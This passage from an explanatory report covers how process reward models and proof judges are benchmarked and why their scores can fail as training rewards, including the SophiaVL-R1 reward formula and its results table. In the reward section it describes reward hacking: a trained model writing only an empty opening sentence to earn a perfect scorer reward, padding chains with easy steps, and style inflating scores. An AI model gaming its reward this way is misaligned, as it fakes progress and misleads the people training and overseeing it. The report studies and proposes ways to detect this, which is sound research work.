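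The two versions of Qwen3-4B show why it's risky to rely on one benchmark. They were trained the same way on different data, and the version trained on human labels scored 8 points higher on ProcessBench but almost 10 points lower on Hard2Verify. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of the 8-point difference comes from ProcessBench's looser rule about justification, but they didn't test this directly.

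The choice of task can also change the ranking. In MPBench, the set of planted errors in chains about images, Xu and colleagues also tested whether models could find just the first error. InternVL2.5-38B had the best score on this task (55.3, against 9.1 for random guessing) but the worst score for finding all errors (28.2, against 50 for guessing). GPT-4o scored slightly lower on finding the first error (51.2) but far higher on finding all of them.

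A judge can also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) therefore compares the judge's explanation and the error location it gives with expert annotations. gpt-oss-120b met this standard on more than 95% of the sound proofs but only 32.0% of the flawed ones. Results were substantially higher when only the verdicts were counted. This test is worth running on any judge whose explanations will be used.

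*PRMBench* and *Reward Under Attack* both compare several scorers on the same flaws, but neither includes knowledge-graph matching or temporal logic. Published figures for the four methods come from different chains and different kinds of label, so comparing them doesn't show which method is best. Running all four on one set of altered chains would be a better way to choose.

### Scores as training rewards

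A score that works well for evaluation can still fail as a reward. Training favours higher-scoring responses, so if a rare kind of bad response scores well, the model can learn to produce it routinely.

Tiwari and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only the score from a process reward model as the reward. With a Skywork scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while the share of right answers never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, but accuracy fell to 0% because the model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

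The Qwen scorer rates a chain by its lowest step score. A sentence that makes no claim contains no error, so using the lowest score as a reward favours chains that make no claims. Using the average instead favours chains padded with easy steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes studies in which models exploited their scorers in both ways, by adding many correct but unnecessary steps or by writing very few steps.

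To find out how much of the Skywork reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward before training was 0.246. After training it was 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%.

The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it may not reflect better reasoning, since accuracy had hardly improved. The base model was also very weak for problems of this difficulty, and a stronger one might have earned some of the reward by solving them.

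Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SophiaVL-R1*, tried to make such rewards safer. They trained a small model to rate the whole chain from 0 to 1 by criteria such as logical soundness and redundancy, regardless of the final answer. A larger model, not people, provided the ratings it learned from. They then combined this "thinking reward" with a reward for the answer:

reward = answer reward + γ × 0.3 × e^(−s/1500) × thinking reward

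Here s is the number of training steps so far, out of 1,500, so the weight of the thinking reward falls from 0.3 to 0.11 during training. The trust weight, γ, depends on the average thinking rewards of responses with right and wrong answers to the same question. It is 1 if the average for right answers is at least as high as the average for wrong ones. Otherwise, it is e^(right average − wrong average). For example, if the right answers average 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.7, γ is e^(−0.3) = 0.74.

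For questions with a single right answer, a wrong answer can score at most 0.3 and a right one scores at least 1. This prevents a wrong answer from scoring higher than a right one, which could happen with Kansal and Jha's graph-based reward. But if the model learns a style that raises the thinking reward equally for right and wrong answers, the trust weight γ doesn't detect it and stays at 1.

The formula also gives less protection when all the responses to a question are right. The training method subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If every answer reward is 1, only the thinking rewards differ, and the division cancels the factors that multiply them. With two right answers whose thinking rewards are 0.9 and 0.7, the adjusted rewards are equally far apart at the start and end of training. The declining weight therefore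 matters only for groups with both right and wrong answers.

The thinking reward gave some responses clearly wrong scores. One chain about a triangle derived an angle of 150°, then dropped that result without a good reason and gave the right answer, 75°. It scored 0.7, while a sound solution scored 0.9. In another case, a response that identified eight key points scored 0.0, while one that identified six scored 0.8.

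Fan and colleagues compared several versions of the reward. The table gives the percentage scores on three of the seven benchmarks they used.

| Reward | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 69.9 | 45.3 | 58.0 |
| Answer and thinking, constant weight | 67.4 | 46.3 | 56.7 |
| Answer and thinking, declining weight | 70.2 | 47.8 | 60.0 |
| Answer and thinking, declining weight and trust weight | 71.3 | 48.8 | 61.3 |

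Adding the thinking reward with a constant weight and no trust weight lowered the results on five of the seven benchmarks, but adding it with both safeguards raised the results on all seven. These benchmarks grade final answers, so they can't show whether the chains became more logical.

The most direct way to test a reward is to train a small model with it, alongside a second run that rewards only the answer. People should then label the steps in a sample of chains from several points in training, without knowing the scores. The sample has to include late chains, because they can contain flaws that no earlier chain had. If the reward rises while the share of sound steps doesn't, the model is exploiting the score. Scoring rephrased versions of some chains can then show whether style is responsible, and tracking chain length can reveal padding or empty responses.
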